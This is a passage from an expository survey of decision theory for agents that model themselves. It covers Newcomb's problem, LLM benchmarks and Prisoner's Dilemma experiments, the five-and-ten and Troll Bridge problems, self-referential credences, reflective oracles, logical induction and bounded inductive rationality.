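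Most of this result comes from the agent's world model, which contained the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. The agent therefore had nothing to learn, unlike the learners that Bell and colleagues studied, which had only their rewards to learn from. The worst-case rule seems to have contributed nothing, because an agent that knows its environment exactly has only one hypothesis, and the worst case over one hypothesis is the same as the ordinary expectation. An agent that maximised expected utility over policies, using the same world model, would have made the same choices.

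The worst-case rule did matter in another experiment by Aryal and colleagues. One of two levers paid out 70% of the time and the other 30%, but in "risky" worlds the better lever occasionally produced a loss of 1,000. They measured how far each agent fell short of what it could have earned with full knowledge.

| How common risky worlds were | Agent | Median shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
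| 99% | Bayesian that thought them 99% likely | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that thought them 1% likely | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that thought them 1% likely | 0.4 |

The rule protected the agent against badly mistaken credences, but it was expensive when the danger was rare.

### What language models say about Newcomb's problem

Language models learn from text in which people argue about decision theory, so they can state a view on Newcomb's problem without ever having faced a predictor. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and several colleagues published DTBench, a set of questions for studying these views. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 questions with correct answers and 130 about attitudes, such as whether to take one box.

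Current models understand the subject well. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the first group of questions right, compared with 40% for random guessing. On the attitude questions, more capable models tend to favour EDT over CDT. The 2024 study found this trend, and Anthropic found it again when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

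This may not show that better reasoners recognise EDT as correct, because the questions rarely distinguish EDT from functional decision theory (FDT). Emery Cooper examined 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT, and in 13 of them FDT gave the same answer as EDT. Some other questions are poor tests of attitude. In one that *Opus 4.7 Part 1* quotes, an assistant notices that a program will train an agent to behave more in line with CDT than EDT. Must it warn the programmer? Answering "no" counts as siding with CDT, although someone who rejects CDT could also think that no warning is required.

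*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked which decision theory is correct. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal poll, found that the major models all favoured taking one box. It suggests that they may have picked up this view from their training text, perhaps from forums such as LessWrong, where many contributors hold it.

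After reinforcement learning on Prisoner's Dilemmas between twins, the model Kimi K2.6 was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT correct. The direction of the change fits Bell and colleagues' theory. They show that when a learner plays against a copy of its own policy, a policy is ratifiable only if neither player could gain by departing from it alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means that both defect, as CDT recommends. The theory may not apply to the method used to train Kimi. But the experiment shows that a model's stated view can depend on the games it was trained on, which have no bearing on whether the view is true.

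### What they do when the other player is similar

Choices in a game are more direct evidence of behaviour. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues had nine models play a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and told them to maximise their own points. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. The prompt also gave the similarity between the two players' decision-making, from 0% to 100%.

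Some models reasoned that the other player would copy their choice with probability *s*, the similarity score, and would otherwise defect. Under this assumption, cooperating earns an expected 2*s* points and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if *s* is above 50%.

With no mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, and each had switched by a score between 60% and 80%. Kundu and colleagues also raised the reward for mutual cooperation to 5 or 10 points, which lowers the calculated threshold to 20% or 10%. Four of the models that had responded to similarity played again, and three of them began cooperating at correspondingly lower scores. The models' written reasoning mostly concerned their own points rather than the total for both players, so they don't seem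 to have cooperated out of generosity.

Other models behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity, on the grounds that defection is better whatever the other player does and that an identical reasoner would reach the same conclusion. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. At 80%, it sometimes gave GPT-5.4 mini's argument for defecting and sometimes calculated that cooperating had the higher expected payoff. Since it gave both arguments in response to the same prompt, it was not following either decision theory consistently.

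Even the models that cooperated did not always treat similarity as evidence. Google's Gemma 4 cooperated when the prompt called the players 90% similar, but not when it called them "10% different". In another test, the similarity score measured only how well the two players' random coin tosses or die rolls agreed, so it was no evidence about what the other player would do. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more when this score was higher. The score mostly did not affect whether Gemma and DeepSeek V4 Pro cooperated, though at 100% one cooperated about a quarter of the time and the other about two thirds.

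Kundu and colleagues chose models that were affordable to run, and none is among the strongest available at the end of 2026. The experiments did not include Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which endorsed FDT every time, so they can't show whether these two models would act on the theory they endorse. Zhou and Ackerman found that models' stated preferences had little effect on their effort, which is a reason not to assume that these two would act on FDT.

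Even if the models always cooperated, this would not show that CDT is wrong, because a causal theorist can reply, as two-boxers do, that each model would have earned another point by defecting. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments are unlikely to settle this dispute.

A model's choices may also reflect the decision theory of whoever scored it during training. *Approval-directed agency* (Oesterheld, 2019) studies agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer, and shows that their behaviour can depend on both their own decision theory and the one the overseer uses to calculate the score. If the overseer scores choices in Newcomb's problem using causal decision theory, an agent that wants only a high score will take both boxes, even if it follows evidential decision theory itself. If the overseer uses evidential decision theory and the predictor is accurate, the same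 agent will take one box.

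## When an agent's reasoning about itself breaks the calculation

The trained agents in those experiments did not work out their choices by reading their own programs, but the ideal agent of the standard theory could. The theory usually assumes logical omniscience, the idealisation that an agent knows every logical and mathematical consequence of its beliefs. A deterministic program's behaviour follows from its code and input, so a logically omniscient agent that knows both also knows what it will choose. This knowledge can make the expected utility calculation contradict itself, give the wrong answer or give no answer.

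### An offer with no consistent answer

Oesterheld and colleagues show the contradiction with the Simplified Adversarial Offer, which they adapted from the sale of two boxes in which followers of causal decision theory (CDT) lose money. An artificial agent has two options, the first of which pays 1/2 for certain. The second pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this problem, picks the first option, and 0 otherwise.

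Suppose that the program is deterministic, and that the agent is logically omniscient and takes whichever option it knows to be worth more.

- If the program picks the first option, the second is worth 1. The agent knows this, so it picks the second.
- If the program picks the second option, the second is worth 0. The agent knows this, so it picks the first.

Each supposition leads to its opposite, so no such agent can exist.

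Logical omniscience is also unrealistic for a more ordinary reason, since nobody can calculate a sufficiently remote digit of π. A faster computer would bring an agent closer to knowing that digit, but it wouldn't help in the Simplified Adversarial Offer, where the ideal itself is inconsistent.

The first option seems to be the sensible choice, because any agent that takes the second gets nothing. An agent could reach this answer by asking what it would get if it took each option, instead of asking what the second option is worth given the choice its program actually makes. But then it has to know what "if I took the second" means when it is already certain it will take the first.

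### Five dollars or ten

In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about how much money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own program and spends a long but limited time searching for a proof of some statement of the form "if I take five, I get *x*, and if I take ten, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes five, and otherwise it takes ten.

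This looks safe, because an agent that takes the ten gets ten. But if the search is long enough, the agent always takes five.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, about formal systems at least as strong as ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. A consistent system can therefore prove that conditional only for statements it can already prove, even if everything it proves is true.

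*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) sets out the proof line by line. The proof uses a self-referential sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P is true".

1. Suppose S is provable. The system can then prove "if S is provable, then P is true". It can also prove that S is provable, so it can prove P.
2. So if S is provable, P is provable too, and the system can prove this.
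3. We assumed that the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". Combining this with step 2, it can prove "if S is provable, then P is true".
4. But that is equivalent to S, so the system has now proved S. By step 1, it can prove P.

To apply the theorem to the two bills, let P be the statement "if the agent takes five, it gets five, and if it takes ten, it gets nothing".

1. Suppose P is provable.
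2. The agent then finds a proof, given enough time. Five is more than nothing, so it takes five.
3. It gets five, so the first half of P is true.
4. It does not take ten. In formal logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is true as well.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. This reasoning used only the agent's program and the rules of the problem, so the agent's formal system can reproduce it.
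6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. The agent finds the proof and takes five.

Every step of the agent's reasoning is valid, so longer reflection would not correct the mistake. P is true only because the agent never takes the ten. The agent rejects the ten because it can prove that taking it would bring nothing, and it can prove this only because it rejects the ten. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof.

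A repair has to block the agent's use of step 4, since it can't deny Löb's theorem. The conditional "if it takes ten, it gets nothing" is true only because the agent won't take ten, so it doesn't show how much money taking the ten would bring. The agent must either stop treating such a conditional as the value of an act or be unable to prove in advance that it will reject the act.

The example is slightly biased towards taking five, because the program takes five whenever it finds a suitable proof and takes ten only by default. Demski and Garrabrant also consider a more even-handed program, which looks for any proof of what both acts bring and then takes the better one. If it tries short proofs first, it takes ten, because it is very easy to prove that taking five brings five and taking ten brings ten. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the world becomes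 harder to predict. If someone replaces the simple rules with equivalent but more complicated ones, the genuine proof becomes longer and the agent finds a spurious one first.

### Why uncertainty is not enough

People have no trouble taking the ten. Someone who knows she will take it may believe something strange about the alternative, such as "I would have to be blind to take the five", but this does no harm because she still takes the ten. The agent in the example has an equally strange belief, but about the better option.

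Demski and Garrabrant give two reasons why the problem often remains even if no real agent can be certain what it will do, if only because its hardware might fail. First, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem may go through the same spurious proof when it reasons about that case. Second, uncertainty gives every act a well-defined expected utility, but that figure may be unreasonable. Suppose a robot is confident that it will take the left path, and that it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly, because a damaged robot would do many other things badly. If that is its whole reason for always going left, it will go left even when the right path is better for an undamaged robot.

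The agent could instead learn what each act leads to by occasionally trying one at random. This works only if it can't predict when it is about to experiment. Otherwise, it can treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices.

Even unpredictable experiments can mislead an agent. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its program. A single random theft may go unpunished, because the interviewer could not foresee it or regards it as a one-off. The agent may then learn from its experiments that stealing is profitable, even though an agent whose normal policy is to steal will not get the job. The value-based learners that Bell and colleagues studied had a similar difficulty, because a single act did not change the policy that the predictor responded to.

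### Troll Bridge

Another repair is the "chicken rule", under which an agent that proves it won't do something immediately does it. If the agent's logic is consistent, it can then never prove that it will leave the ten on the table, so the spurious proof fails. But *Troll Bridge*, an online essay about results by Sam Eisenstat, shows that the rule allows another bad argument of the same kind.

An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a utility of −10, if and only if the agent crosses for a bad reason. In the version for agents with credences, the agent is certain of everything it can prove. It follows a form of the chicken rule, which means that it takes an option if its credence that it will do so is zero. Otherwise, it takes the option with the higher expected utility. The troll treats a zero credence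 in crossing as a bad reason to cross.

Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to an explosion. It is then certain that crossing is worse than wading, so it could cross only because of the chicken rule. That is the bad reason, so the troll would blow up the bridge. So if it is provable that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to one. By Löb's theorem, it is provable that crossing leads to an explosion. The agent is then certain that crossing would be disastrous, and it wades.

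The agent wades because it is certain that crossing would cause the explosion, so it would still wade if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001. A sensible agent would admit that it can't be sure of its own logic, think that the bridge is probably safe, and cross. Experience doesn't fix the problem. According to the essay, one kind of learning agent that also reasons logically could cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 on each trip, and then discover the proof and stop. A reinforcement learner that does no logical reasoning is not vulnerable to this argument, and can keep crossing if it starts out optimistic about the bridge.

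The essay compares the agent to the woman who gives up a harmless smoking habit because smoking would be a sign of a lesion. The agent avoids the bridge because crossing would be a sign of faulty logic.

One commenter defended the agent in a version without credences. In this version, the agent crosses only if it can prove that crossing is best, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent's logic is inconsistent. To cross, the agent would have to prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do, so it is right to stay away. The essay's author replied with an example from chess. A player should work out what a move leads to before deciding whether it would be mad to play it. Otherwise, she might avoid a good move because it looks mad, when it looks mad only because she avoids it. The reply is more convincing for the version with credences, where the agent could weigh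 the risk and would usually gain by crossing.

### The value of an act that will not happen

To compare acts, an agent needs a value for each of them, including the ones it won't perform. If it knows that its program will take the five, the usual ways of interpreting "if I took the ten" run into trouble:

| Interpretation | Result |
|---|---|
| Logical implication | True whatever follows, so "I would get nothing" and "I would get a million" both hold |
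| Probability given the act | Undefined, because it requires dividing by zero |
| What happens in the most similar possible situation where the program takes the ten | No such situation exists, because the program's output is a mathematical fact |

The second row is the problem for evidential decision theory (EDT). The probability of getting $10 given that the agent takes the ten is

P(gets $10 | takes ten) = P(gets $10 and takes ten) / P(takes ten) = 0/0

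CDT seems to do better with the robot because it considers an outside intervention, but it produces the contradiction in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. We can consistently imagine something pushing the robot's arm towards the ten while its program still outputs "five", and the robot would then get $10. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, if the program's output stays fixed at the first option while the agent takes the second, the second yields 1, so the agent should switch.

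The remaining possibility is to use logical counterfactuals, as functional decision theory does, and imagine that the program itself gives a different output. Demski and Garrabrant point out that most existing accounts of counterfactuals don't cover these, because they deal with things that could have happened. If 6288 + 1048 were 7337 instead of 7336, working calculators would presumably display 7337, but it is unclear how much of the rest of arithmetic should change.

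The difficulty is easy to overlook because we usually consider decision problems from outside. We describe the two bills first and then ask how various agents would do, as if we could insert any agent into the same world. This makes the outcome a function of the agent's act, but an agent inside the world has no such function to consult.

Demski and Garrabrant accept that counterfactuals might be inventions of the agent and that none might be correct, but they think this leaves the main puzzle unsolved. Intelligent agents in the real world do make decisions, yet nobody has managed to specify how an agent that can reason about itself compares alternatives.

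### Credences about one's own credences

Self-knowledge can cause a contradiction even when an agent has nothing to decide. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) adapts an example from the philosopher Hilary Greaves. Alice's boss is insecure and promotes only people who lack confidence. Alice can't fake a lack of confidence, so she will get the promotion if and only if her credence that she will get it is below one half. She knows this, and she knows her own credences.

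If Alice's credence that she will be promoted is one half or more, she can work out that she won't be, so her credence should be zero. If it is below one half, she can work out that she will be promoted, so it should be one. No credence is therefore consistent with what she knows. The case has the same structure as the Simplified Adversarial Offer, with Alice's confidence in place of the agent's choice. We have to give up at least one of three assumptions: that she understands the boss's rule, that she knows her own credences, or that her credences obey the laws of probability.

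The philosopher Michael Caie discussed a sentence of this kind, which is true exactly when one's credence in it is below one half. In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), he argued that it can be rational to break the laws of probability, and one of his arguments concerns accuracy. A common measure of inaccuracy, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between each credence and the truth (1 for a true sentence and 0 for a false one). Caie thinks Alice should judge each set of credences by how accurate it would be if she adopted it.

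| Credence in promotion | Credence in no promotion | Is she promoted? | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | No | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | No | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 1 | No | 0.125 |

No set of credences does better than the last row, but the two credences add up to 1.5 instead of 1.

Bets do not help Alice find a coherent credence. Suppose she will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if she is promoted, at a price equal to her credence. If her credence is one half or more, she will pay at least 50 cents for a ticket that is certain to be worthless. If it is lower, she will sell the ticket for less than 50 cents and then pay out $1. A Dutch book normally shows that an agent's credences are faulty, but here one exists against every credence she could have.

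Campbell-Moore rejects Caie's standard of accuracy because of what else it would require. Consider the sentence "my credence in this sentence is at most one half". The most accurate credence to adopt is exactly one half, which makes the sentence true. The agent would then be only half confident of a plain fact about its own credences, so an agent can give up the laws of probability and still be unsure what its own credences are. For Caie's sentence, the standard can also recommend a credence of one half in the sentence and zero in a trivially equivalent one. In other cases it recommends a negative credence, unless we rule out negative credences beforehand. The recommendations can also change with the measure of inaccuracy, and can differ from the credences that would minimise betting losses.

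Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, argue that Caie's kind of standard evaluates the wrong thing. They borrow Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a detective who follows a man round a shop and writes down what he buys. If her notes don't match his basket, the mistake is in the notes. Beliefs, like the notes, are good when they fit the world, not when they make the world fit them. Changing one's credences to influence events is an action, which can have good results without leading to a rational belief.

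Another of Greaves's examples shows why the distinction matters. Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children can read her mind, and they are certain to come out if she becomes certain that no child is in front of her. If she denied what she sees, she could be right about all ten. This would raise her overall accuracy on some measures, but it would obviously be irrational for her to believe that the child she sees isn't there.

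On this approach, Alice should ask how accurate different credences would be in the world as it is, given her current credences. If her credence in promotion is one third, she will be promoted, so the most accurate credence is one. This removes Caie's reason for recommending 0.5 and 1, but it never lets her settle on a credence. Once her credence is one, she will not be promoted, so the most accurate credence is zero. Once it is zero, she will be promoted, so the most accurate credence is one again.

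Campbell-Moore replies to the betting argument that Alice should not bet at her credences, because those credences determine whether the bet wins. People have reason not to bet at their credences in other situations too, such as when the bookmaker knows more than they do. This seems right, and it means that her sure loss is not evidence that her credences are irrational. But neither reply removes the original contradiction, which involved no bets and no measure of accuracy.

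In *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, Bowen (2021) recommends suspending judgement about such sentences, and represents this attitude with imprecise credences instead of a single number. Sentences about whether one has suspended judgement then raise a new problem, and Bowen responds with attitudes that are themselves indeterminate.

### Are these problems artefacts?

A sceptic can reply that all these failures come from an unrealistic ideal. No real agent is logically omniscient, and the trained agents described earlier do not choose by searching for proofs. Oesterheld and colleagues call their example extreme and unrealistic, and *Troll Bridge* does not expect such cases to be common.

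Reasoning with probabilities also avoids some of the trouble. Löb's theorem is a serious obstacle for an agent that has to prove that its future versions will meet certain standards. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with noticing that this obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. But the Troll Bridge argument still applies to such an agent if it respects the proofs it finds and eventually finds the one about the explosion.

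Demski and Garrabrant use the five-and-ten problem because it isolates a gap in the theory, in a case where the agent knows everything about the world and only has to pick the larger sum. They do not predict that intelligent machines will run into trouble by inferring their own actions. They add that dropping the assumption of logical omniscience does not close the gap, since an agent can know what it will do without knowing every logical truth.

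The strongest evidence that the problem is more general comes from agents that reason about each other. When one player tries to predict another, the second player's environment contains something that refers to the second player, who may also benefit from proving the prediction wrong. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that these are the features of the Simplified Adversarial Offer, and they are present in ordinary games. Rock-paper-scissors leads to a contradiction if each player can foresee the other's move, as programs that read each other's code might, and picks the move that beats it.

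A predictor that announces its forecast causes similar trouble. If an agent always does the opposite of what it hears, no announced forecast can be accurate. If the agent would fulfil more than one forecast, the predictor can control its behaviour by choosing which to announce. The agent can protect itself by choosing its pattern of responses well, but this requires comparing patterns that it will not follow.

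Ahrenbach finds a related problem in the logics of knowledge and belief that game theorists use to describe ideal players. The most common logic of belief assumes that agents know what they believe and never believe a contradiction. If they can consider sentences such as "if I believe this sentence, then P", Löb's theorem applies to their beliefs, and the logic implies that they believe a contradiction. Excluding such sentences would avoid this, but people understand them easily. Game theorists also rely on common knowledge, which they often define by a statement that refers to itself: "P is true, and everybody knows this statement".

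The sceptic is probably right about the particular mistakes. An agent takes the five or refuses the bridge only if it chooses in an unusual way, and people and simple learners don't choose like that. The sceptic's reply is weaker against the Simplified Adversarial Offer. An idealisation is usually harmless because limited agents do better as they get closer to it. But the standard theory recommends no choice in this problem, so an agent that learned more about its own program would not get closer to a recommended one.

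## Theories of rational choice for agents that model themselves

The Simplified Adversarial Offer has no solution for an agent that is deterministic, is logically omniscient, and takes whichever option it knows to be worth more. A theory that recommends an option in such cases has to drop at least one of these three requirements. The theories discussed here change what an agent can know about programs, including its own, whereas infra-Bayesianism mainly changes how an agent combines its hypotheses.

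### An oracle that can toss a coin

One program could try to predict another by running it, but if the other is doing the same, neither ever finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this with an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions ordinary programs can't. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that use that same oracle. The best-known oracle, which determines whether any given ordinary program will eventually stop, isn't enough here because it doesn't, in general, cover programs that consult an oracle themselves.

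Each question to the oracle asks whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability greater than a given number *p*. The oracle says yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is smaller. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

This last rule prevents contradictions. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is more than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would never output 1, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, where the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle handles all such questions consistently at once.

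An agent with two options can use a single question to choose between them. Let U₀ and U₁ be the options' expected utilities, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent asks about a test program that outputs 1 with probability

(U₁ − U₀ + 1) / 2

which is more than one half exactly when option 1 is better. By following the answer, the agent always takes the better option, and it chooses at random only if the two are equally good.

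The theorem of Fallenstein and colleagues determines what such an agent does in the Simplified Adversarial Offer, though they do not discuss that problem. Let *s* be the probability that the agent takes the sure 1/2. The other option pays 1 if a run of the agent's program takes the sure 1/2. Because the oracle's random answers are independent, that run may not match the agent's actual choice, so the other option has expected value *s*. If *s* were more than 1/2, the agent would always take the other option, and *s* would be 0. If *s* were less than 1/2, the agent would always take the sure option, and *s* would be 1. So *s* must be 1/2.

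Whether this even mixture is a good result depends on what the predictor can see:

| How often the agent takes the sure 1/2 | Average payoff if the predictor relies on a separate run | Average payoff if the predictor foresees the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 75% of the time | 0.5625 | 0.375 |
| 50% of the time | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0 | 0 |

If the prediction comes from a separate run of the agent, the even mixture earns as much on average as the sure option. An agent that chose its whole policy in advance would do better than either by taking the sure option three quarters of the time. The theory excludes predictors that foresee the random answers, but against such a predictor the even mixture would earn, on average, only half of what the sure option guarantees.

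The agent maximises expected utility in the sense of causal decision theory (CDT), since it compares its options while holding the rest of the world fixed. Its even mixture resembles the equilibrium that Brian Skyrms's deliberating agent reaches, except that here the oracle supplies the randomness.

The same reasoning explains how these agents play games. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins a dollar if the choices match, and the other wins it if they differ. If the players are deterministic and can foresee each other's moves, no pair of choices is stable, because one player would always do better by switching. With a reflective oracle, each player's program is part of the other's environment. A player gives an option some probability only if no other option does better against the other player's actual probabilities. When this is true of both players, they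 are in a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, this means each plays heads half the time.

Fallenstein and colleagues also prove the converse, that for every Nash equilibrium of a game, some reflective oracle leads the agents to play it. The theory therefore doesn't determine which equilibrium to expect. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor and can pass only if both keep left or both keep right. One oracle makes them both keep left, another makes them both keep right, and a third makes them choose at random and often collide. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the only equilibrium is for both to defect, so these agents defect even against exact copies of themselves.

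A reflective oracle achieves this consistency, but no ordinary program can serve as one. Jan Leike and colleagues later showed that a program can approximate a reflective oracle with guesses that eventually settle, but their result gives an agent no way to know when the guesses have settled.

The theory also leaves open the question raised by the five-and-ten problem. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent already has a function that specifies what would happen if it performed each act. An agent with this function will take the ten, because the function gives $10 for that act whatever the agent actually does. But an agent inside the world has to work out that function for itself.

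### Credences set by a market

Oracles remove the limits on what an agent can compute. Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, is instead a theory of what credences a reasoner with limited computation should have about mathematical claims. Such a reasoner can't meet the usual standard of avoiding every Dutch book. If your credence in a theorem you haven't proved is 0.7, someone who has found a proof can pay you 0.70 for a ticket certain to be worth 1.

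Logical induction weakens the requirement so that a limited reasoner can meet it. It treats the reasoner's credences each day as prices in a market for tickets, each of which pays $1 if some mathematical claim is true. A trader is a reasonably fast program that decides what to buy and sell based on the prices. It exploits the market if its possible gains grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The weaker requirement is that no trader exploits the market. A trader may still make $1,000 from the reasoner's mistakes, as long as it can't keep doing so forever.

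Garrabrant and colleagues gave an algorithm that meets this requirement, though it is far too slow for practical use. They proved that its credences converge and obey the laws of probability in the limit. The algorithm also learns patterns before it can prove them. For example, if no quick method predicts the remote decimal digits of π, its credence that such a digit is a 7 approaches 10%.

The algorithm can also handle sentences like the one about Alice, who will be promoted if and only if her credence that she will be is below one half. An analogous case is a series of claims, each of which is true if and only if its own price on a certain day is below one half. Traders would profit by buying if the prices stayed clearly below one half, because the claims would be true, and by selling if the prices stayed clearly above it, because the claims would be false. The prices therefore approach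 one half. Alice's contradiction doesn't arise, because a logical inductor's beliefs about its own credences are only approximately accurate.

An agent that maximises expected utility using these credences can stay wrong about the consequences of acts it is sure not to take. Suppose the delivery robot's credences wrongly imply that the long corridor is blocked, so it always takes the short one. A bet on what it would find in the long corridor pays out only if it goes there. Since it never does, traders neither make nor lose money on their predictions about that corridor, and nothing corrects the mistake.

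The formula of evidential decision theory (EDT) has the same weakness, because a tiny change in an almost irrelevant credence can reverse the agent's view of an act. If the robot's credence that it will take the long corridor is 0.001, and its credence that it will both take that corridor and arrive safely is 0.0001, then its probability of arriving safely if it takes that corridor is 10%. If the second credence rose to 0.0009, this probability would rise to 90%.

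Oesterheld and colleagues credit Garrabrant with identifying the problem. They note that an agent could solve it by sometimes acting at random, but think a theory of rationality should not require this. Logical induction thus gives credences that an expected utility maximiser could use, but does not provide a rule for applying them to every act.

### Testing what hypotheses promise

In Oesterheld and colleagues' own theory, bounded inductive rationality, an agent faces a long series of decisions with rewards between 0 and 1. In each one, it chooses an option, estimates the reward it will get, and then observes only the reward it gets. The theory doesn't depend on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

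The agent considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within some time limit. In each round, a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent must meet two conditions:

- It does not overestimate. In the long run, its estimates are on average no higher than its rewards.
- It covers every hypothesis. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends, and may go on rejecting it only if it keeps failing. More precisely, the sum of (reward − promise) over the tests must fall without limit.

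Neither condition is enough alone. An agent could avoid overestimating by always expecting no reward, but it would then have to reject hypotheses whose promised rewards are achieved, which the second condition forbids.

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, the hypothesis "take the sure option and expect 1/2" is always exactly right, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. After that, the agent's estimate must be at least 1/2, and because it must not overestimate, its average reward must be at least 1/2 too. The other option gives no reward whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take the sure 1/2 with a frequency that approaches 100%. The rival hypothesis "take the other option and expect 1" overestimates the reward by 1 in every test. The agent must keep testing it, but less and less often.

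This is the result in the top row of the table. The version that Oesterheld and colleagues analyse belongs in the last column, because its second option never gives a reward when the agent takes it. The contradiction disappears because the agent never needs to know what reward that option would have given in the rounds when the agent didn't take it.

The same argument proves that if one option guarantees at least a certain reward, and the agent can easily identify both the option and the amount, then in the long run the agent's average reward is at least as high as the average guaranteed amount. These agents therefore learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the larger bill in the five-and-ten problem. A buyer of this kind who repeatedly met the seller of the two boxes would also learn to stop losing money, since he could always keep it by walking away.

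Another theorem covers random payoffs. Suppose the agent can take a fixed sum *x* or a bet that pays 1 if a distant binary digit of π is 1, and it cannot predict the digit. When tested, the hypothesis "take the bet and expect 0.49" earns more on average than it promises, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same argument works for any value below one half. The hypothesis "take *x* and expect *x*" is always right. To earn as much as these hypotheses promise, the agent has to take the bet when *x* is below one half and the fixed sum when it is above. The result holds for truly random payoffs and for those that only look random to an agent with limited computing power.

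Oesterheld and colleagues also show how to build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but can't bid more money than it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward, so hypotheses that break their promises run out of money. Each hypothesis also gets a small allowance, for example 1/(*n* · *i*²) for hypothesis number *i* in round *n*. The total allowance per round shrinks towards zero, so overbidding does less and less damage. Each hypothesis still receives an unlimited amount over time, so it can always afford another test.

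The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different action and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never test that promise, because it would never take the recommended action.

The theorem shows that two such agents playing each other can settle arbitrarily close to any pattern of play that gives both more than they can guarantee themselves. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 for a lone defector, a player can guarantee itself 1 by defecting, so steady cooperation is one such pattern. Each agent cares only about the current round, so it does not cooperate out of fear of later retaliation.

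But the proof shows only that cooperation is possible, not that it is likely. It constructs two agents with timing coordinated so that each tests a tempting hypothesis only in rounds when the other's action makes it fail. For example, each tests "defect and expect 3" when the other is also defecting, so it earns 1 instead of 3, which counts against the hypothesis. Without this coordination, two agents might not cooperate.

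A more common standard for learners is to minimise regret, the gap between what the agent earned and what it would have earned from its best option. Oesterheld and colleagues object that minimising regret can lead an agent to earn less. In one of their versions of Newcomb's problem, an agent that always takes the first option earns 0.75 but has a regret of 0.25, because the second option would have earned it 1. An agent that always takes the second option earns only 0.25 but has no regret, because the first would have earned it the same. Their own theory favours the agent that earns 0.75, though someone who follows CDT would defend the other.

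Expected utility maximisation follows from the theory but isn't part of its definition. If the options are lotteries whose expected values the agent can calculate, the agent learns to do at least as well as the best of them. The theory still applies when the expected value of an act isn't well defined. In problems with predictors, its advice mostly agrees with EDT, because the agent judges each option by what happens when it takes that option.

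These guarantees hold only in the limit. An agent could make a billion bad choices first and still meet both conditions. The agent also learns to maximise only its reward in the present decision, so it would not learn to accept a small loss today for a better choice tomorrow. The theory also does not specify how confident to be in a particular theorem, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether they could add the kind of coherence that logical induction provides.

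### Predicting oneself along with the world

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, keep the idea of an agent that plans ahead using probabilities, but have it predict its own actions too. Its hypotheses are "universes", each describing both how the agent behaves and how everything else responds. After a history *h*, the probability it assigns to observing *e* if it performs act *a* is

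P(e | h, a) = Σ w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a)

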